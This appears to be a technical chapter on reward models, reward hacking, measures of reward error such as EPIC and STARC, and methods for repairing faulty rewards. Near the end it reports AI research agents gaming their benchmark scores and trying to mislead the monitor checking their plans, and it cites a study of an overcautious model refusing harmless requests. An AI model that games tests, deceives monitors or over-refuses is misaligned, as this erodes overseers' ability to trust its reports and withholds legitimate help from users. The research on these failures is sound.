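Even if the comparisons and the behavioural model stay the same, the form of the reward model can change what it learns. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two common forms. An explicit reward model is the kind described at the beginning, with a final layer that outputs the score. An implicit reward model has no such layer. It calculates the score from the probability that the language model gives to an answer:

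score = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

Here β is a fixed scaling factor. An answer gets a positive score if training has made it more likely. Both forms can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry penalty.

Razin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit reward models on a public set of comparisons, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and repeating each run three times. They measured how often each reward model gave the higher score to the answer labelled as better. The implicit models usually did worse than the explicit ones on new examples of the same kind and on paraphrased or translated answers. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and programming, which the training data didn't include.

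One suggested explanation was that an implicit model's task is harder because it must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle about finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but generally hard to find. The implicit model picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%. It couldn't produce a single correct route, which shows that a model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them.

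They attribute this to implicit models depending more on exact wording. Training raises the probability of the words in a preferred answer, which may leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it. An explicit model uses the language model's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings.

The experimenters knew the true objective in the puzzle and could check every route. The larger comparison had only recorded preference labels, so a high score means that a reward model agrees with those labels, including any mistakes in them.

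## How can the gap between a reward and the true objective be measured?

Anyone who retunes a reward needs to know whether a change has brought it closer to the true objective. In a simulation, researchers can write both down as lists of numbers and calculate the straight-line distance between them, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that this distance is unreliable, because it can be large between rewards that agree and small between rewards that conflict.

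The cleaning robot example shows this. The owner's reward R has six numbers, a 1 for each of the three actions in a clean room and a 0 for each of the three in a dirty one. R and 100R rank all policies in the same order, but the distance between them is 99 × √3, or about 171. The distance between 0.01R and −0.01R is only about 0.035, although they rank policies in opposite orders.

Developers who train a reward model on comparisons usually test it on comparisons they held back, and count how often it gives the preferred output the higher score. This accuracy doesn't depend on the reward's scale, but it covers only the kinds of behaviour in the test data, and optimisation moves the system away from those behaviours. The reward for collecting dirt would score 100% on comparisons of robots that only wait or tidy, but training on it still produces the looping robot.

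The most direct test is to train a policy under the learned reward and score it by the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this takes a lot of computation and that a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward. A good result can also mislead. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The robot goes to A, but if someone later blocks the way there, it goes to C, the place the user likes least.

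### Standardising rewards before comparing them

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which needs no training. It ignores scale and potential shaping, since neither affects which policy is best. The calculation has two steps:

1. Standardise each reward so that any shaping cancels out.
2. Take a sample of steps, calculate the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards, and convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

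The distance is 0 for rewards that rise and fall together exactly, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

If a reward depends only on the states where a step starts and ends, its standardised form is

R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for steps that start in s, and M is the average over all steps. Shaping with a potential P lowers the reward for every step out of s by P(s), so it lowers m(s) by the same amount, and subtracting m(s) cancels the change. The term γm(s′) does the same for the state where the step ends. (The general formula also averages over actions.)

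The robot can take four kinds of step in its room, and we can treat them as equally likely. The table shows three rewards before and after standardising, with γ = 0.9.

| Step | Clean floor | Dirt collected | Dirt collected, minus 1 per spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays dirty | 0 → −0.45 | 0 → −0.275 | 0 → −0.05 |
| Dirty to clean | 0 → 0.45 | 1 → 0.275 | 1 → 0.05 |
| Clean to dirty | 1 → −0.45 | 0 → 0.225 | −1 → −0.05 |
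| Stays clean | 1 → 0.45 | 0 → −0.225 | 0 → 0.05 |

The reward in the last column is equivalent to the owner's reward. Before standardising, its correlation with the clean-floor reward is −0.71, so the two appear to conflict. After standardising, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. Without the penalty, the correlation is 0.10 and the distance is 0.67.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of the learned reward's best policy:

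regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

K measures how much more often some step occurs under the best policies than in the sample. In the room, K is 4 and the reward's root mean square is 0.71, so the limit on regret is about 450 times the distance. No policy there can have a regret above 9, so the guarantee rules nothing out unless the distance is below 0.02.

EPIC's averages also include steps that cannot happen, by design, because they might become possible in another environment. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that this causes problems for learned rewards. A reward model trained only on a home robot rolling across rooms will give an arbitrary number for a robot that teleports across one. Their distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to predict where actions lead and averages over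 those steps instead.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on a simulated robot arm. A policy trained on a reward learned from direct numerical labels scored 82.3 by the true reward, while one trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored only 32.8. EPIC placed the comparison-based reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for the label-based one), but DARD ranked the two correctly (0.064 for the comparison-based reward and 0.050 for the label-based one). DARD relies on the environment staying much the same. They also found that it works poorly where neighbouring steps earn almost identical rewards, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison.

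### Limits on regret from above and below

Both distances leave in one difference that has no effect on behaviour, the redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes. EPIC and DARD can treat the earlier gamble on +10 or −10 as different from one that always pays 0. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that removes everything that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. One version works as follows:

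1. Pick any fixed policy and calculate V(s), the expected return from each state under it.
2. Replace the reward for each action with the average, over its possible outcomes, of R − V(s) + γV(s′).
3. Divide all the resulting numbers by their overall size, and measure the straight-line distance between the two sets.

For the cleaning robot, the idle policy is easy to calculate with. Under the owner's reward, waiting forever is worth 10 in a clean room and 0 in a dirty one. Collecting dirt becomes 0 − 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, spilling becomes 1 − 10 + 0 = −9, and everything else becomes 0. Dividing these values by the size of the adjusted reward gives 0.71 for collecting and −0.71 for spilling. The plain reward for collecting dirt gives 1 and 0 for the same two actions, so its distance from the owner's reward is 0.77.

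| Reward | EPIC | STARC | Regret of its best policy | Largest loss from a wrong ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt, minus 1 per spill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dirt, minus 2 per spill | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0 | 8.18 |
| Dirt only | 0.67 | 0.77 | 4.26 | 8.10 |

The last column gives the most the owner could lose if the robot switched from one policy to another that the reward ranks at least as high. A penalty of 2 points produces a tidy robot if training finds the best policy. But a robot that always collects promptly and spills in one clean step out of nine has a true return of 8.18, and the penalty cancels all its other reward. The reward therefore ranks it level with a robot that never cleans.

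Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance bounds this largest loss from above and below. As a share of the difference between the best and worst possible returns, the loss lies between two constant multiples of the distance. If the distance is zero, the rewards rank all policies identically, which the theorem about hackable rewards requires of a safe proxy. Any other measure with both bounds can differ from a STARC distance only by constant factors. Those factors matter in the table, where the two faulty rewards have almost the same largest loss but one STARC distance is more than twice the other.

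Skalse and colleagues tested the distances in less tidy cases by generating random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and comparing 49,152 pairs of random rewards. They then correlated each distance with the regret from following the best policy for the wrong reward.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, straight-line size and distance | 0.856 |
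| STARC, sums of absolute values instead | 0.873 |

Skalse and colleagues found that the details of a method can matter as much as the choice of method. With a different way of measuring size and distance, EPIC's correlation fell to 0.052. In environments too large to list every state, researchers also have to estimate the distances from samples. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the real distance was 0. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the four tested rewards in a sensible order, but their absolute values were hardly usable.

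### How far the reward is optimised

Each of these distances gives a reward a single number regardless of how long anyone trains on it, but the loss on the true objective depends on how far training goes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models in an influential experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of the true objective. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels.

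They optimised each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original, or KL. For best-of-n, KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of KL, the gold score followed these curves:

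best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. At first the α term grows faster and the gold score rises. Later the β term grows faster and the gold score falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of 16 answers raises the gold score by 0.99, the best of 1,000 by 1.25, and the best of 60,000 by only 1.16. Gao and colleagues proposed the first curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000, which was a good test of it.

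For the gold score to fall, the proxy has to be wrong in a new way about answers unlike those it learned from. Random error alone wouldn't cause the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Picking answers with high proxy scores then favours noise as well as quality, so only half of the apparent gain is real, but the gold score never goes down. Now suppose instead that longer answers were better throughout the training data. The proxy may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to errors of this kind, and β shrank as the proxies grew.

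Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so the same KL can be safe with one method and excessive with the other. Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

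Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they could not describe the relation as neatly as for model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula for it. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, the largest gain in true reward is roughly

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(pM)))

where σ is the spread of quality among the answers and p is the share of them that are relevant to a given prompt. The idea is that M comparisons can identify the best of at most about M answers, and the best of M normal draws lies about σ√(2 ln M) above the average. Optimising beyond a KL of ln(pM) gains nothing more, because the data contain no further information about which answers are better, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

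Such a formula implies steeply diminishing returns: if p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the relation over that range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. A curve in ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the test can't distinguish the two, but it clearly rules out growth in proportion to M, which explained only 57.1%. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fit better by a wider margin. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool instead of training a policy. They leave policy training and tests on human preferences to future work.

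### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

How much an error matters also depends on whether training ever acts on it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest case, each possible answer has a number called a logit that sets its probability, and training changes the logit at the rate

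(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the current average reward)

An answer that scores below the average therefore becomes less likely, and an answer that the model almost never gives hardly changes at all.

They illustrate the consequences with a best answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8, and bad ones worth −1. Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 1%, 19% and 80%, so that the average reward is −0.64. The logit of the best answer grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.64 = 0.016, and that of the mediocre answer at 0.19 × 1.44 = 0.27, about 17 times as fast. Soon the model gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8, and progress almost stops, with the best answer rarer than before. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the average starts at −0.98, only the best answer scores above it, and training favors the best answer from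 the start.

By its effect on training, then, a wrong reward can belong to any of three classes:

- **Harmful**: a bad answer scores higher than the best one, which leads to reward hacking, or it gets a middling score and holds training up.
- **Benign**: the answer scores below the average anyway, or the model hardly ever gives it.
- **Beneficial**: a common but mediocre answer scores too low, which keeps training from settling on it.

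The theory assumes a much simpler model than a real language model, but Shang and colleagues found the same effect when they trained a language model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting a response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one. The model could learn both when it got a point only for satisfying both, even though that reward seems less informative.

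Accuracy on comparisons counts all these errors equally. Shang and colleagues tried a version that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the language model's current average. They trained four language models under 13 reward models each and checked which measure better predicted the improvement. The new version usually did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so even a better count of errors evidently captures only a small part of what determines the result.

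### Reward-model benchmarks

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, but how well that score predicts the model's usefulness depends on how they use it. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which ask the reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. They scored 113 reward models on it and then used each to choose the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and other skills. The models' benchmark scores and their results on these tests had a correlation of 0.87.

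The results were different in reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues trained one language model under 17 of the reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for good training results, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

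The formulas above suggest one reason for the contrast. Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a KL divergence of only 1.8 from the original model, and every candidate is something that model would write anyway. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model and produce answers that no benchmark contains.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict the tastes of individual users. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-n sampling and at 0.37 with their ranking after reinforcement learning. Both figures are low, though two older benchmarks reached at most 0.14. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write reasons before giving a verdict. The accuracy of the verdicts predicted training results only weakly, but a score based on both the verdicts and the reasons correlated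 with those results at 0.947 on one dataset. This is promising because a model that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason may well fail on new answers. However, the score applies only to reward models that give reasons, and somebody has to decide which reasons are right.

### When nobody has the true reward

EPIC, DARD and STARC all take the true reward as an input. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that it is rarely available outside benchmarks and suggest two substitutes. Researchers can train a reward model on a very large set of human judgements and compare other rewards with it. They can also train reward models by several methods and look for a cluster of similar ones, since a result that many methods reach is more likely to be correct. This second approach is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes, but reward models that all learn from annotators who like flattery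 will all reward it.

The language-model experiments also rely on stand-ins for the true objective. The gold score in Gao and colleagues' curves comes from a reward model trained on human labels, and they note that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between those labels and what people intended. Shang and colleagues also used a reward model as the stand-in.

EPIC does allow a calculation with a stand-in, because like any distance it obeys the triangle inequality:

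distance(learned, true) ≤ distance(learned, stand-in) + distance(stand-in, true)

If a learned reward lies 0.1 from the stand-in, and the stand-in lies 0.2 from the true reward, the learned reward is at most 0.3 from the true reward. A developer can compute the 0.1 from the two models, but to get the 0.2 they need either the true reward or an assumption about how good the human judgements were.

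## How is a faulty reward corrected in practice?

Designers often fix a faulty reward by adding a term to it, such as the cleaning robot's penalty for spilling. With several recent methods, a person still has to recognise the bad behaviour, but a program works out which rewards to change.

### Adding a learned correction

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call their method Preference-Based Reward Repair. It never edits the reward that the designer wrote. Instead it adds a second term:

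repaired reward = written reward + g(s, a, s′)

Here g is a neural network that gives a correction for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The method also needs a reference policy, such as an existing set of rules or an imitation of a few demonstrations. This policy can be mediocre, because its job is to provide a contrast. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy under the repaired reward, which at first is just the written one.
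2. Record courses of action from the trained policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask a person to compare them in pairs, one from each policy.
4. Refit g to all the comparisons collected so far.

Suppose the written reward gives points for dirt, so training produces the looping robot, and the reference policy is the tidy robot, which the owner prefers. The written reward gives the looping robot a return of 5.26 and the tidy robot 1.00, a difference of 4.26. The looping robot has a visit count of 4.74 for spilling, so a correction of −0.9 per spill closes the difference, which matches the threshold we found earlier by hand. A slightly larger correction ranks the tidy robot higher.

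Raising the tidy robot's return would also have put the pair in the right order. The method favours lowering the worse return by minimising the sum of three terms:

- the usual Bradley-Terry penalty for the repaired reward;
- λ₁ × the average of g(A)² + g(B)², over pairs A and B that the written reward ranks correctly;
- λ₂ × the average of g(better)², over pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly.

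For a whole course of action, g is the total correction along it. The λ₁ term discourages changes to the parts of the written reward that already match the person's preferences. The λ₂ term penalizes raising the reward of the better course, so most of the correction lowers the reward of the worse one. Both weights shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the comparisons can eventually outweigh this bias.

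A choice among four options shows why the direction of the correction matters.

| Option | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B, chosen by the reference policy | 3 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 9 |

Training under the written reward leads to A, and the person says that B is better. If the program lowers A's reward below 3, D has the highest reward, and D is the best option. If it instead raises B's reward above 10, the system chooses B, copying the reference policy, and every later round compares B with itself. The choice of question also matters, because with 100 options and randomly chosen pairs, it would take 50 questions on average to reach one that included A.

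The method can also stop too soon. If C were really worth 12, the system would still move to D after the first correction. The person would prefer D to B, and the written reward would already rank D above B, so no further correction would lead the system to try C. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore prove only that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. By then, the data already include comparisons between the two. If the person had preferred the reference policy, the corrected reward would rank it higher, and training would have moved away from the current policy. The proof assumes error-free judgements, a correction that fits all of them, and training that finds the best policy under the corrected reward.

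Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also analyse a version that explores further when the reference policy isn't informative enough. Its total regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round shrinks. This result assumes that returns are a weighted sum of known features. Their main experiments use the simpler version, because the extra exploration is intractable for complex rewards.

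### Four simulated tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on tasks that earlier researchers had built to provoke reward hacking.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | What training on it produces | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Cheap treatment that harms the patient | 1,521 |
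| Self-driving cars joining a motorway | Pays for average speed | Cars that block the slip road so that motorway traffic flows freely | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | Pays for standing at a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered | A robot that stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

A program that knew the true reward, rather than a person, made all of these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula. Researchers commonly do this, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that so many expert judgements would cost too much. At one minute each, a single round of the pandemic task would take someone 104 hours. But the simulation also removes most of the difficulties described in earlier sections. The simulated judge had one fixed objective, saw everything that happened, and made mistakes that followed the assumed formula exactly. The researchers also tried noisier answers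 in the gridworld. A slight increase in noise made no difference, but performance fell when they doubled the noise setting, which would lower a judge's accuracy from 90% to 75% on some pairs.

One study compared reward repair with five alternatives. One alternative trained on the written reward with a constraint that kept the policy close to the reference policy. Two learned a reward from scratch, one with that constraint and one without. The other two learned a correction to the written reward using only the standard penalty, one with the constraint and one without. A policy trained on the true reward showed the best result anyone could expect.

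After two updates, reward repair was well ahead of all five alternatives on every task except traffic, where learning from scratch did equally well. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. The main results came from three runs per method, so the researchers later added six more. Reward repair then beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round on every task except traffic. No alternative significantly beat it on any task once the comparisons had begun.

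In further tests, the method worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy, which suggests that variety in the comparisons matters more than a skilled reference. It also worked with written rewards that were too low in places, although it needed more comparisons in the gridworld. It failed to reach good performance when the researchers replaced the gridworld's written reward with a random one, so the designer must still supply a rough idea of the task for the method to correct.

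Finally, the researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. Results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance eventually got worse in the insulin task. The comparisons had covered only the behaviour that shorter training produces, so longer training could produce behaviour that the reward still scored wrongly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. That is sensible, but it means the correction applies only to that training length, and a developer who later wants a more capable system will have to make new comparisons.

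### Why comparisons have to keep up with the policy

Developers collect new comparisons of the current policy's behaviour, refit the reward model and train the policy again. They do this because optimisation moves the policy away from the behaviour the reward model learned from.

Repeated rounds of correction don't guarantee steady progress. In the four simulated tasks, policies trained on a reward learned from scratch often improved in one round and got worse in the next. In the gridworld, the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, but after about 1,800 comparisons the learned reward gave the robot credit for standing on any square with a tomato, so it stayed on one. Small changes in a reward can cause large changes in behaviour, and a developer who can't observe the true return won't know which round produced the good policy.

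The choice of pairs also matters. When the researchers drew both members of half the pairs from the current policy, learning was slower at first in the gridworld and pandemic tasks, and later performance fell in the insulin task. The pandemic policy ended up better, though, so adding such pairs late in training may help. This evidence comes from simulated control tasks. The earlier finding that a highly ranked reward model can fail on a language model with a different base fits the same explanation, but that work didn't test repeated rounds.

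*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) also adds a correction to an existing reward, but without a reference policy. The existing reward may come from a designer, a language model or demonstrations. A neural network takes this reward's value as one of its inputs and adds an offset between −1 and 1. The network learns the offset from comparisons, using the standard Bradley-Terry loss.

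On simulated robot tasks, the method worked well. In a button-pressing task, fine-tuning a reward learned from demonstrations stalled at a 20% success rate, while keeping that reward fixed and adding an offset reached 100%. The starting reward also gave some protection against bad labels:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Success without a starting reward | Success with a hand-written one |
|---|---|---|
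| 10% | 16.0% | 98.8% |
| 15% | 2.3% | 46.0% |

The method worked even when the starting reward was inverted, because the offset network learned that low values went with preferred behaviour. Most of the labels again came from a program with access to the true reward. In one test, five volunteers supplied 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and the robot learned faster with the starting reward than without it. But the screen showed the volunteers each clip's total reward as a guide, so their answers were not fully independent of the reward the method was supposed to recover.

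Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the same approach as one of their five alternatives, and it did badly. In the gridworld, the written reward sent the robot to the sprinkler, so every comparison was between two trips to the sprinkler. The simulated judge preferred trips that passed more tomatoes, so the correction raised the reward for those few squares. The robot kept returning to them and never explored the tomatoes in the other half of the grid. The researchers suspect the method succeeded on the robot arm because the starting rewards there already led towards the goal. If they are right, comparisons from the current policy are enough when a reward is incomplete, but when a reward leads the system somewhere useless, the comparisons need to include behaviour from other sources.

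### Finding the fault inside a language model

A chatbot's reward is a large neural network, so a developer can't read it to find the faulty term, and outsiders usually have no access to it. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning and infer a reward that would explain the change.

For each prompt, a network called the reconstructed reward sees one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and learns to pick out the trained model's answer:

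probability of picking answer i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over all five answers

If the trained model's answer scores 2 and the others score 0, this probability is 65%, compared with 20% for a random guess. An answer earns a high score if training has made it much more common. As with other inverse reinforcement learning, several rewards could explain the same change. Beigi and colleagues accept this because they want a reward that explains the behaviour well enough to repair it, even if it differs from the one developers used.

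Next, the researchers split each score into contributions from separate features, such as one that might respond to unnecessary caveats. They do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes another network's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They then take a small set of known hacked answers and look for features that contribute unusually much to their scores. The method flags any feature whose contribution is more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, if a feature normally adds 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but adds 0.6 on the hacked answers, it is three standard deviations above normal and is flagged.

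Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on five existing reward models, whose rewards were known. The reconstructed and known rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 and agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. With GPT-4 as the judge, a policy trained on the reconstructed reward won an average of 48% of comparisons against the model it was meant to reproduce. A win rate of 50% would mean that GPT-4 could not tell the two apart.

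For a model that had learned to write at length, the method flagged 22 recognisable features, which covered elaboration, repetition, caveats and padded lists. For an overcautious model, it flagged 19, such as standard refusals and hedging phrases. The total contribution of the flagged features also helped detect hacked answers. Given one hacked answer and one normal one, it was higher for the hacked answer 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the proxy reward.

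The researchers then retrained the models in several ways. The gap in the table is the proxy score minus the score from a better reward model, which stands in for the true objective. The refusal rates come from a separate experiment on overcaution.

| Training | Gap | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the proxy reward | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| InfoRM, the best earlier method tested | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
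| Ignoring the flagged features | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Subtracting points for the flagged features | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own cleanest answers | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

Capping the flagged features' total contribution worked almost as well as subtracting points for them. These are large improvements, and the method doesn't need the original reward or any record of the training. But it needs roughly 100 to 500 examples that someone has already labelled as hacked. If they all show padding, the method will target padding and may miss flattery. Whoever chooses the examples decides what counts as a fault. A caveat that is padding in an answer about pasta may be essential in one about medicine.

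### Automated correction against known tests

Both repair methods rely on somebody recognising bad behaviour. Once researchers have a test for that behaviour, they can automate much of the remaining work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to agents built on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, in small open models. They could change both how a model learned and what it learned from, so their task was broader than retuning a reward. The tests served the same purpose as the fitness measure in a reward search.

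Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents were free to choose their approach but could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test data. Most of their methods trained the model on its own answers.

Three to five public benchmarks measured each kind of behaviour. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

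share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80%, for example, achieves half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. Three shares of 0.4 have a geometric mean of 0.4. Shares of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 have the same ordinary average but a geometric mean of only 0.26, so the agents gained little by excelling on one benchmark and neglecting the others. A method failed outright if it clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

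Chen and colleagues then checked whether the gains went beyond the benchmarks the agents had optimised. They had kept one benchmark per problem hidden, and the agents' leading method beat the original model on all ten. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In conversations with Petri, a program that sets up scenarios to draw out bad behaviour, the retrained models did better on almost every problem. The improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised only a single benchmark.

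For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On all seven problems the researchers tackled, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human proposal. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method was also picked from about 150 attempts, so some of its lead is luck.

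The agents also engaged in reward hacking, and 39 of their 1,601 proposed methods involved cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others copied the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the program that checked their plans. None of the detected attempts became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed others.

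Correction works on these ten problems, as far as tests can show. The checks were stricter than in most of the work described here, and the hidden benchmarks make simple memorisation unlikely. But all ten problems involve faults that people had already named and learned to measure. An automated researcher that had only the tests OpenAI ran on its GPT-4o update, for example, would have had no sycophancy score to improve. Chen and colleagues make the same point about rare or unknown failures. They also haven't tested whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

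In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The result scored 65% on a Petri audit, the trial's only measure, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Sonnet 5 had optimised for the audit itself, the score is weaker evidence of how the model behaves outside it.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that on harder problems, even honest automated researchers may make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers may then be confident in a system that is still faulty. This is compatible with the results on the ten problems, where a benchmark could expose a bad method within hours. The same confidence would be dangerous on questions that have no such check.

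### Training while the target is uncertain

A developer who can't yet tell what is wrong with a reward can limit how much the system exploits it. One way is to start from a trusted policy and penalise the system for moving away from it. *Correlated Proxies* proves how much protection this gives. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, measured on what the trusted policy does, and measure all gains in standard deviations of the reward concerned. Then

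true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

χ² measures how differently the new policy behaves. It compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action, and it grows very quickly when the new policy often does something that the trusted one rarely did. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.9 and χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.375. If the same proxy gain required a χ² of 4, the formula guarantees only that the true reward has fallen by no more than 0.375. The result also requires that the new policy never does anything that the trusted one never did.

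Chatbot developers already use a penalty of this kind, but they usually base it on the KL divergence, which grows more slowly than χ². Suppose the trusted policy spends 1% of its time on some behaviour. If the new policy goes from spending 10% of its time on it to 50%, the KL divergence grows about 11-fold and χ² about 30-fold. The usual penalty also compares the policies' actions in each situation rather than the situations they reach. In the insulin task, a policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, which adds little to the penalty, and still leave the patient with dangerous glucose levels. The two comparisons are equivalent when a chatbot's whole answer counts as one action.

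The table shows average true returns on three of the tasks used for reward repair, where higher is better. For staying close, it reports the return from the best of several penalties.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Proxy, staying close | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

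Staying close to the trusted policy prevented disaster every time. It also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 21% in the pandemic task. The drawback is that the penalty also rules out good policies that are very different from the trusted one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found the same limit with their weaker reference policies, where reward repair did better than staying close. The figures in the table are also somewhat better than a developer could expect in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty. The theory gives a formula for the strength, but it contains r, which a developer can only estimate.

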